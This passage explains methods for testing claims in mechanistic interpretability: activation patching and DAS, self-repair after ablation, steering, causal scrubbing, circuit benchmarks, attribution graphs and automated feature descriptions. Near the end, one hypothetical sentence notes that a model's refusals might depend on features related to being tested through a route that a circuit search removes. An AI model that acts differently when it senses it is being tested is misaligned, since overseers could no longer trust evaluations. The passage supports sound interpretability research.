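The results were quite different for a direction in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The corresponding figures were 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent, where anything above 100 means that the wrong name came out ahead on average. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through. They expect misleading directions in many MLP layers, because a large share of the dimensions in an MLP's hidden activation have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 Small, that share is at least three quarters, since the hidden activation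 has 3,072 dimensions and the output only 768.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the researchers behind DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main objection is that the test for an illusion would also classify h₃ as one, and h₃ is the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the part of h₃ that does not affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch using this vector keeps only 20 per cent of the effect.

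That calculation uses a shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the vector's whole line, which requires a vector of length 1. With that correction, both h₃ and the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) keep their full effect. The network has a single output number, so only one direction in its hidden state, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, and both candidates reduce to that direction once the parts that don't affect the output are removed. Without the correction, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than h₃ does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot be trusted in this network, although the problem is that it fails to distinguish the two directions.

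Patching h₁, h₂ and h₃ separately tells them apart, but only if those three numbers are the right units to examine. Makelov and colleagues concede that someone could rotate the axes of the hidden state so that (1, 1, 0) looked like the genuine route and the others looked idle. They argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, and there is independent evidence that different components have different functions.

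Wu and colleagues also object to the metric, which is the percentage cut in the logit difference. The patch in GPT-2's MLP flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. They note that a 50 per cent cut in the logit difference could mean that a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual effect was larger. GPT-2 normally makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a cut of 46.7 per cent would reduce this to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with an effect of this size would change the answer. The direction therefore has a real influence on the answer, although patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

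Another criticism is that, in a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce. This is fair, but it does not apply to the experiment with names, where they tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, they flipped about 4 per cent of answers by patching the MLP and 70 per cent by patching the residual stream, so the two teams largely agree on the measurements. They disagree about how to interpret the MLP direction, which Wu and colleagues treat as a fact about the geometry of the network. Patching there does change the output, but the results for the whole layer and for random weights are strong evidence against the further claim that GPT-2 uses this direction to keep track of the names. Wu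 and colleagues do not account for those results in their reply.

### States that no input produces

Every ordinary state of the tiny network has the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produced (0, 1, −1), and the genuine patch along h₃ produced (−1, 0, 1). Neither state fits this form, so an unnatural state is not enough to discredit a patch.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, like the mismatched h₁ after the patch along h₃. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, like h₂ in the misleading patch. Which departures matter also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that an edit controls the output, it does not matter which pathway the edit uses.

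Grant and colleagues give a geometric argument for why departures from ordinary states are hard to avoid. Suppose ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (r, r), which is 1.4 times as far from the centre as the disc's edge. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured departures in real models for three common methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and DAS.

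One of their examples is a circuit with three units that classifies a state as "A" if any unit switches on. The third unit stays off for all ordinary states. Adding the average difference between A states and B states to the two possible B states makes the circuit classify both as "A", as a researcher would hope, but in one case only because the third unit switches on. Moving the edited states back into the region of ordinary A states undoes both flips. An edit can also leave the answer unchanged on every tested prompt but change it in another context, because it has brought some later unit close to its threshold.

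Liu and Chen studied how often patches succeed in this way. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them. DAS's successes depended on them heavily. When DAS was trained on a task of choosing "he" or "she", and the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal activity, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly through those pathways.

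The distance between the patched activation and the nearest ordinary ones did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, successes by the wrong route were closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen used a better test, which repeated the patched run while holding each later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2 Small they also trained DAS with a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers, which reduced the share of successes that came by the wrong route on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

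In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard patching methods. When DAS was barred from the direction it would normally find and from the activations' main axis of variation, the test flagged none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of the 154 successes on verb agreement depended on later neurons outside their normal range.

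These figures suggest that ordinary patches seldom work through neurons in abnormal states, at least in models of this size and on simple grammatical tasks. They provide little evidence about pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6 per cent of the resulting successes, compared with 80 to 94 per cent for the more visible kinds.

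### Ablations that later components undo

An ablation can also understate a component's role. If removing an attention head barely affects the answer, the head may do little in normal runs, or later components may have compensated for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates these cases by measuring how much each layer directly adds to the score of the most likely next token, then measuring the other layers again after replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In that experiment, another attention layer made up for part of the loss.

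Ablating one layer typically affected only a few later ones, so the compensation was not a general disturbance. It also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. The same work found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when that token has less support, some of an ablation's effect will disappear even though no other component has taken over the ablated component's work.

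*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect head by head in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the final score if nothing later reacts to it. Self-repair is then the part of the expected loss that does not happen:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

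If an ablation removes a direct effect of 1.5 but the score falls by only 0.3, self-repair is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, or 80 per cent of the effect removed. To avoid measuring noise, the study averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect. A small drop after an ablation therefore refutes the claim that the model cannot do without the head, but the model may still normally use it.

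Ablating components in pairs can reveal a dependence that single ablations hide. Suppose head X normally contributes 1.5 to a logit difference of 3.0, head Y contributes 0.2 and the rest of the model contributes 1.3. When X is ablated, Y's contribution rises to 1.4.

| Edit | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate X | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Ablate Y | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Ablate both | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Ablate X and hold Y at its normal output | 1.5 | 1.5 |

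Each head looks unimportant on its own, but the drop for the pair is more than three times the sum of the single drops. Y may react to the loss of X, or both heads may always be fully active, with either one enough for the answer. The test in the last row distinguishes these explanations by ablating X while patching in Y's output from the normal run. The full drop of 1.5 now appears, so in this example Y's reaction had hidden it.

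Testing every pair of attention heads takes a lot of computation, since even GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Compensation can also be spread over more than two components, so finding no effect from any single head or pair does not show that the heads are irrelevant.

### Steering shows control, not use

Patching inserts values that the model produced on some input, but steering adds a direction at whatever strength the experimenter chooses. Steering therefore makes it easier to control a model through a direction it never uses. In the tiny network above, h₂ is zero for every input, so ablating it changes nothing. But adding 1 to h₂ in state B gives (−1, 1, −1) and changes the output from −1 to 1, and steering along h₂ at other strengths could set the output to any value.

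A successful steering run can support the claim that adding a direction at a given strength makes the model refuse more often, but it leaves open whether the model's own refusals involve that direction. To investigate this, an experimenter can record how much activation along the direction varies in ordinary runs, patch in only values from those runs, and ablate the direction. Other parts of the model can compensate for the ablation, which is called self-repair, and obscure its effect, so none of these tests is decisive on its own.

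Even the claim about control needs a comparison. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model. A direction fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment with planted hints, is a stricter comparison because it also includes the effect of the fitting procedure. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend also varying the strength of the edit and measuring tasks that it should not affect.

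In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of edit on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". If a feature stands for references to Paris, for example, strengthening it should produce more of them. In the results, revised in 2025, success varied between features and between models. For simple, concrete topics, edits based on the model's own vocabulary scores worked better than edits based on SAE features or probes. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental correlations and that many SAE features were mislabeled. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than editing the model.

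Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that scores attempts to make a model answer in a chosen language. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines use of the right language with relevance to the question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 32 languages, an English prompt asking for the language scored 67.7, steering with a direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, and steering with SAE features scored 42.3. The SAE edit added the reconstruction error back, so lost information does not explain the low score. However, SAEs were available for only five layers, and the two steering methods used different layers, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the features.

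The wording of the prompt can affect the result as much as the method does. In another 2026 experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, researchers strengthened a set of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B to help it classify film reviews. The model's classification score rose from 45 to 82 out of 100 with one prompt template, but only from 86 to 89 with another. The features would therefore look far more powerful in a paper that reported only the first template than in one that reported only the second.

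The side effects of steering tend to grow with its strength, and published experiments sometimes steer very strongly. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplied feature values by up to 15, which raises doubts about whether the model would reach similar states without intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite earlier findings that constantly strengthening refusal features can damage unrelated abilities. Some newer systems steer only when a separate check detects a harmful request. This can reduce the damage, but any improvement may come from the check rather than from a better steering direction.

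## Claims about whole circuits

A claim about a circuit covers which components perform a task, what each of them computes, and how their results combine, so patching one activation tests only part of it. To test the whole claim, researchers write it as a small algorithm, match each step to a part of the network, and predict the effect of swapping activations between runs.

### Swapping an intermediate result

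Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher claims that one part of it computes a + b and later layers add c. The researcher can test this claim with an interchange intervention, which makes the same edit to the claimed algorithm and to the network, then compares their answers.

Take a base input of (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and a source input of (4, 6, 9), with the answer 19. In the algorithm, we replace the base value of a + b, which is 3, with the source value, which is 10. The algorithm then adds the base value of c and returns 13. In the network, we patch the site's activation from the source run into the base run. The claim passes on this pair of inputs if the network also returns 13. Other claims about the site predict other answers:

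| What the site supplies | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The final answer | 19 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 6 |

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the edited network and the edited algorithm agree.

Even a perfect score can't show whether the addition has already happened at the site. If the site stored only a and b, and a later layer added them, the swap would still give 13. Patching only part of the site might distinguish these cases. If that reliably replaces a and leaves b alone, the site contains more than the sum.

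### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention should change the model's answer in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not affect the model's behaviour if the claim is right. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced causal scrubbing in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

In the adding network, the two-step hypothesis implies that the site's activation can come from any input where a + b is 3, such as (0, 3, 8). The activation that carries c can come from any input where c is 3, such as (7, 5, 3). Activations that play no part in the hypothesis can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps in the same run, working backwards from the output, and repeats them with many randomly chosen inputs. The inputs (0, 3, 8) and (7, 5, 3) have the answers 11 and 15, but if the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed network still returns 6. If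 b also reached the output by another route, that route would now carry a random value, and the answer would often be wrong.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The broadest hypothesis was that three attention heads determine the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The scrubbed model kept 93 per cent of its performance, on a scale where 0 is its error with shuffled labels. When the researchers added claims about how the heads obtain this information, the figure fell to 72 per cent, so some of the added claims were wrong or incomplete.

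A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder, so the lower score doesn't make the detailed hypothesis a worse explanation. Its test included runs that combined activations from up to 51 inputs. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would permit no swaps, and would score 100 per cent without explaining anything.

A low score can also guide revision. In a two-layer model, the textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35 per cent of performance. Letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and adding more routes for information, raised the score to 86 per cent. Because the researchers made these changes while watching the score, 86 per cent is weaker evidence than the same result for a hypothesis fixed in advance.

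Causal scrubbing can pass a false hypothesis. When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John, some attention heads copy a name to the output and others make that name less likely. On prompts where the copied name is correct, the opposing heads only make the output worse. If a hypothesis omits them, the test scrambles their output and the score improves, which can hide that the hypothesis also omits something useful. The method also cannot distinguish properties that always occur together in the data, like being a doctor and being a man in the translation example.

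### Scores on a shared benchmark

Researchers used to test each circuit in their own way, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the sum in the adding network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition that used the benchmark.

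To score a circuit, the benchmark leaves the circuit's activations alone and replaces all others with activations from an altered prompt. It then computes

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference between the right answer and the altered prompt's answer. Like the share restored by a patch, faithfulness is a fraction of a gap, and it equals 1 when the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark repeats the calculation for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and measures the area between the resulting curve and a constant 1. Zero is therefore a perfect match.

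On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.03, and the best competition entries scored 0.02. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best listed score was 0.18. Results did not always carry over between models. One entry scored 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on that task in a Qwen model. Scores also depended on the replacement used in the search. Edge attribution patching scored 0.29 instead of 0.03 in GPT-2 Small when it estimated effects with average activations.

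A second measure takes the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that do the task well score higher. On the Mary and John task, the top score was 2.43 in GPT-2 Small and 3.20 in Gemma-2 2B. A score can exceed 1 only if some of the circuits prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they omit components that work against the right answer. Such a circuit describes the model poorly even though it does the task well. The two measures also favoured different methods.

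The track for variables uses interchange interventions. These are the accuracies in Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, at each method's best layer:

| What the experimenter swaps | City's continent | City's country | Carried 1 in addition | Answer to a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 62 | 53 | 45 | 100 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 58 | 100 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 57 | 55 | 99 |
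| A subspace found by DAS | 83 | 64 | 65 | 100 |
| Best competition entry | 89 | 79 | 65 | 100 |

Swapping the whole activation works perfectly for the chosen answer but badly for continents, presumably because it also swaps the city's other attributes. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than neurons across the benchmark. The addition result counts against the claim that Llama adds using a schoolbook carry. If Llama stored the carry in one of the tested places, and DAS had found it, swapping it should have worked far more often than 65 per cent of the time. In Gemma-2 2B, no method exceeded 44 per cent.

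The competition entries beat DAS by adding a non-linear step to the search. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have. The higher scores may therefore reflect what the search learned as well as what the model computes. Makelov and colleagues raised a weaker form of this problem about DAS.

### From Dallas to Austin

Interchange interventions need a candidate algorithm to test. An attribution graph supplies one for a particular prompt by tracing which features contributed to the answer and through which other features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

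In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then edited them in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model name something that was not a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

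This edit should have failed if the Texas features had played no part in the answer. But the output "Sacramento" does not show that the inserted features represent "California" rather than "Oakland", since both lead to the same capital. The evidence for that distinction is the texts that activate the features and their separate place in the graph.

### A graph of a substitute model

The features in an attribution graph come from a trained substitute for the original model's MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train this substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLP outputs with few active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reproduced outputs at that layer and every later one.

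When the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention pattern to that of the original run. These corrections make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

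A substitute model can work differently from the original even when its features look sensible. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute built one layer at a time had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. A cross-layer substitute merged these repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read. If the original model also repeats these steps, the simpler graph leaves them out.

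Editing the original model therefore provides evidence that comparing outputs cannot. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the Texas and California features belong to the transcoder, while "Sacramento" comes from the original model. A misleading transcoder would tend to predict effects that the edits don't produce, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder.

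Some of the apparent agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. A feature can write to many layers, so the experimenters choose a range of layers and hold the activations there at edited values. Within that range, the direct effects on other features have to match the graph. Only later effects can contradict it, which is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final output. The experiments in *Circuit Tracing* also keep attention as it was in the unedited run, so they can test what information attention moved but not why.

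### How often the graphs hold up

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes. This fraction does not measure how often interventions confirmed predictions.

For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same edits in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The evidence therefore supports links between neighbouring features better than long chains of links.

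An experiment can support only part of a claim about a circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit while keeping the tens. By the same reasoning, suppressing features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation of the two paths but not this account of how the last digit changes.

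### How many explanations pass

More than one circuit for the same behaviour can pass every test. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. Explanations are identifiable under a method if only one explanation of a behaviour can meet the method's criteria.

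They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this with simple logic, for example:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Algorithms that compute XOR all produce the same outputs but can differ in their intermediate steps. To explain how the network computes XOR, a researcher has to say which algorithm it uses and which neurons perform each step.

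The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and checking whether the candidate still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions worked every time. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

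There are so many explanations partly because XOR has only four possible inputs. A description of a neuron's behaviour has to fit only those four cases, give or take some noise, and many descriptions will. Consistent with this, training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect.

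But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

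Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations can serve equally well if the goal is only to predict or control a model. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to know which steps the model takes.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and ran each condition three times. Every run used the same search method, ACDC, which removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

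The circuits for different word-frequency groups looked different, with an average overlap of 37 per cent in the largest model (the connections two circuits share divided by all the connections in either). But repeated extractions for the same group overlapped by only 38 per cent, so word frequency accounted for little of the variation.

In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, and removing any circuit brought accuracy almost to zero. To test whether the differences between the frequency groups' circuits mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added connections found for only one group to those found for all groups. The added connections helped the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as the group they came from, depending on the model. If these connections had performed a step needed only for rare words, they should have done little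 for common ones.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The Pythia circuits are imperfect substitutes, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, but circuits found with the more common words scored only 72 per cent on the rarer ones.

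A circuit's score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. An evaluation can keep only the selected connections, or it can keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. For the connections common to all groups, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect if a paper reports only the higher score.

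### Different settings, different claims

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the study asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible statements. It used the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small and varied seven choices:

- the search objective
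- the method of ablation
- the corrupted prompts
- the evaluation metric
- the size threshold
- the prompt wording
- the random seed

Every option came from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent of the total) was that a large circuit lies in early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) was that a small one lies in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

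Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits. The search therefore finds real structure in the model, but two analysts would still often disagree about where that structure is.

Half of all pairs shared 4 per cent of their connections or less. Mahale also checked whether circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent, but chance would produce about as much. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

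kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to the Pythia study.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and chose its settings so that the circuits performed well. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that performed badly. A third of them had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent across circuit sizes, and 51 per cent is close to guessing when the choice is between two names. Two circuits that answer at random will agree only as often as chance predicts, so their low agreement is not evidence about whether circuits that can do the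 task work alike.

The studies also define "interchangeable" differently. In the Pythia study, it mainly means that connections found under one condition help under another. For Mahale, it means that two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits can meet the Pythia study's standard without meeting Mahale's. If each circuit is right on 95 per cent of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of prompts, and kappa is zero.

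The same arithmetic weakens one of the Pythia study's arguments. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, and the study cites this as evidence that the circuits behave alike. But the circuits' average accuracies were between 88 and 96 per cent, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The argument that the circuits are interchangeable therefore depends on the transfer tests.

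To settle the disagreement, someone would have to find equally accurate circuits with different search methods and test whether they transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a second method, a refinement of edge attribution patching that does well on the MIB benchmark. For models above 160 million parameters, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC at the same circuit size. One likely reason is that the copying task requires the exact next word, while the benchmark measures only how strongly a circuit prefers one answer to another.

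### Sufficient parts and "the mechanism"

Running the model can refute the claim that a set of connections is enough to do a task on a given list of prompts. The experimenter replaces every other signal, and the claim fails if accuracy falls below the stated threshold. The claim has to specify the replacement and which connections it includes, because either can change the result. To test whether the same connections are necessary, the experimenter replaces only their signals, and the claim fails if accuracy holds up. Interchange interventions, which replace the activation at a site with one from a different prompt, can refute the claim that the site supplies a particular variable.

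Calling a circuit "the mechanism" can mean two things. It can mean that no other set of parts would be enough to produce the behavior. A single rival circuit refutes this, and the Pythia study found many. Confirming it would require checking every possible circuit, which is feasible only in tiny networks. The claim can also mean that the model normally takes the circuit's steps and no others. Passing the tests doesn't settle this if a rival circuit also passes. A new intervention could decide between the circuits if they imply different results, but there may be other rivals that nobody has thought of.

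A circuit can reproduce a model's behavior and still leave out parts that the model normally uses. Suppose a circuit reproduces a model's refusals on 500 harmful requests and contains no features related to being tested. This shows that the model can refuse those requests without such features. But it may still use them in normal runs, through a second route that the search for the circuit happened to remove.

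## Written descriptions of single features

People can read a circuit made of SAE features only because the features have labels. Without them, the graph for the Dallas prompt would show only numbered directions feeding into one another. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more, too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Software runs the model being studied on a large collection of texts and records how strongly a feature fires at each token. Another language model, the explainer, then reads the passages where the feature fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal text".

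The explainer generalises from a few extreme cases. Its description also applies to texts outside those cases, so running the model on new texts can show that the description is wrong.

### How researchers score a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, along with a test called simulation. A language model reads the description and a new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step. Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token.

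Paulo and colleagues proposed sorting tasks that take less compute in 2024. In detection, a judge, again a language model, reads the description and a set of passages and picks out those where the feature fires. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description identifies the right words as well as the right passages. A common score for both is the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

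These three tests compare a description with ordinary runs. Intervention scoring checks whether the description predicts how the output changes when someone edits the feature.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Suppose the explainer has labelled a feature "legal text", and we run the model on 150 new passages.

| Passages | Feature fires on |
|---|---|
| Legal passages | 45 of 50 |
| Random passages | 5 of 50 |
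| Formal business letters | 40 of 50 |

We can score the label by its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of legal passages on which the feature fires + share of other passages on which it does not) / 2

The average accuracy is (90 + 90) / 2 = 90 per cent when the comparison passages are random, but (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 per cent, barely better than guessing, when they are business letters.

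The feature fires on legal passages, as the label "legal text" suggests. But readers also take the label to mean that the feature seldom fires on anything else, and random passages hardly test this. Most of them are neither legal nor formal, so "legal text" and "formal writing" give the same prediction for them. On all 150 passages, "legal text" scores 72.5 per cent. "Formal writing" scores 87.5 per cent if we count the legal passages and the letters as formal and the random passages as informal.

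The business letters are hard negatives, texts that lack the property in the label but resemble the texts that have it. A score of 90 per cent means little unless we know which negatives the researchers used. In their table of evidence for feature descriptions, Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions of when a feature fires on unseen examples as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Researchers still have to think of the right negatives, and the label would have kept its 90 per cent if nobody had tried business letters.

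Descriptions of image features do much worse on hard comparisons. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, took 1,000 SAE features for each of several image datasets and paired images that the model represented similarly but that differed greatly in how strongly the feature fired. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra then had to pick the image on which the feature fired more strongly. With only a written description of the feature, it was right 59 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did best on ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and worse on sets containing only birds or only cars, where the differences are finer.

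The judge did better in every setting when it saw the strongest-firing images instead of a description. The same model had written the descriptions from such images, so the descriptions had lost some of the information. Adding images on which the feature fired weakly raised accuracy to between 68 and 77 per cent. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples can't compare them with weaker ones.

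### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A feature description such as "legal text" can mean that legal text makes the feature fire, which running the unmodified model can refute. It can also mean that the feature pushes the model towards legal wording. Testing that requires changing the model's internal activity, for example by strengthening the feature and checking whether words like "herein" become more likely.

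A description of what activates a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" on two prompts that otherwise have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

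Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that descriptions based on activating texts often failed to capture what features did under steering. They instead based descriptions on the tokens a feature promotes. One method calculates which tokens the feature's direction would favour if the model converted it straight into vocabulary scores. Another strengthens the feature during a run and lists the tokens that become more likely. These descriptions captured a feature's effects better than those based on activating texts, and combining the two kinds worked best for predicting both when a feature fires and what it does. The vocabulary calculation is quick, but it ignores what later layers do with the feature, so its descriptions still need to be tested by editing the feature during a run.

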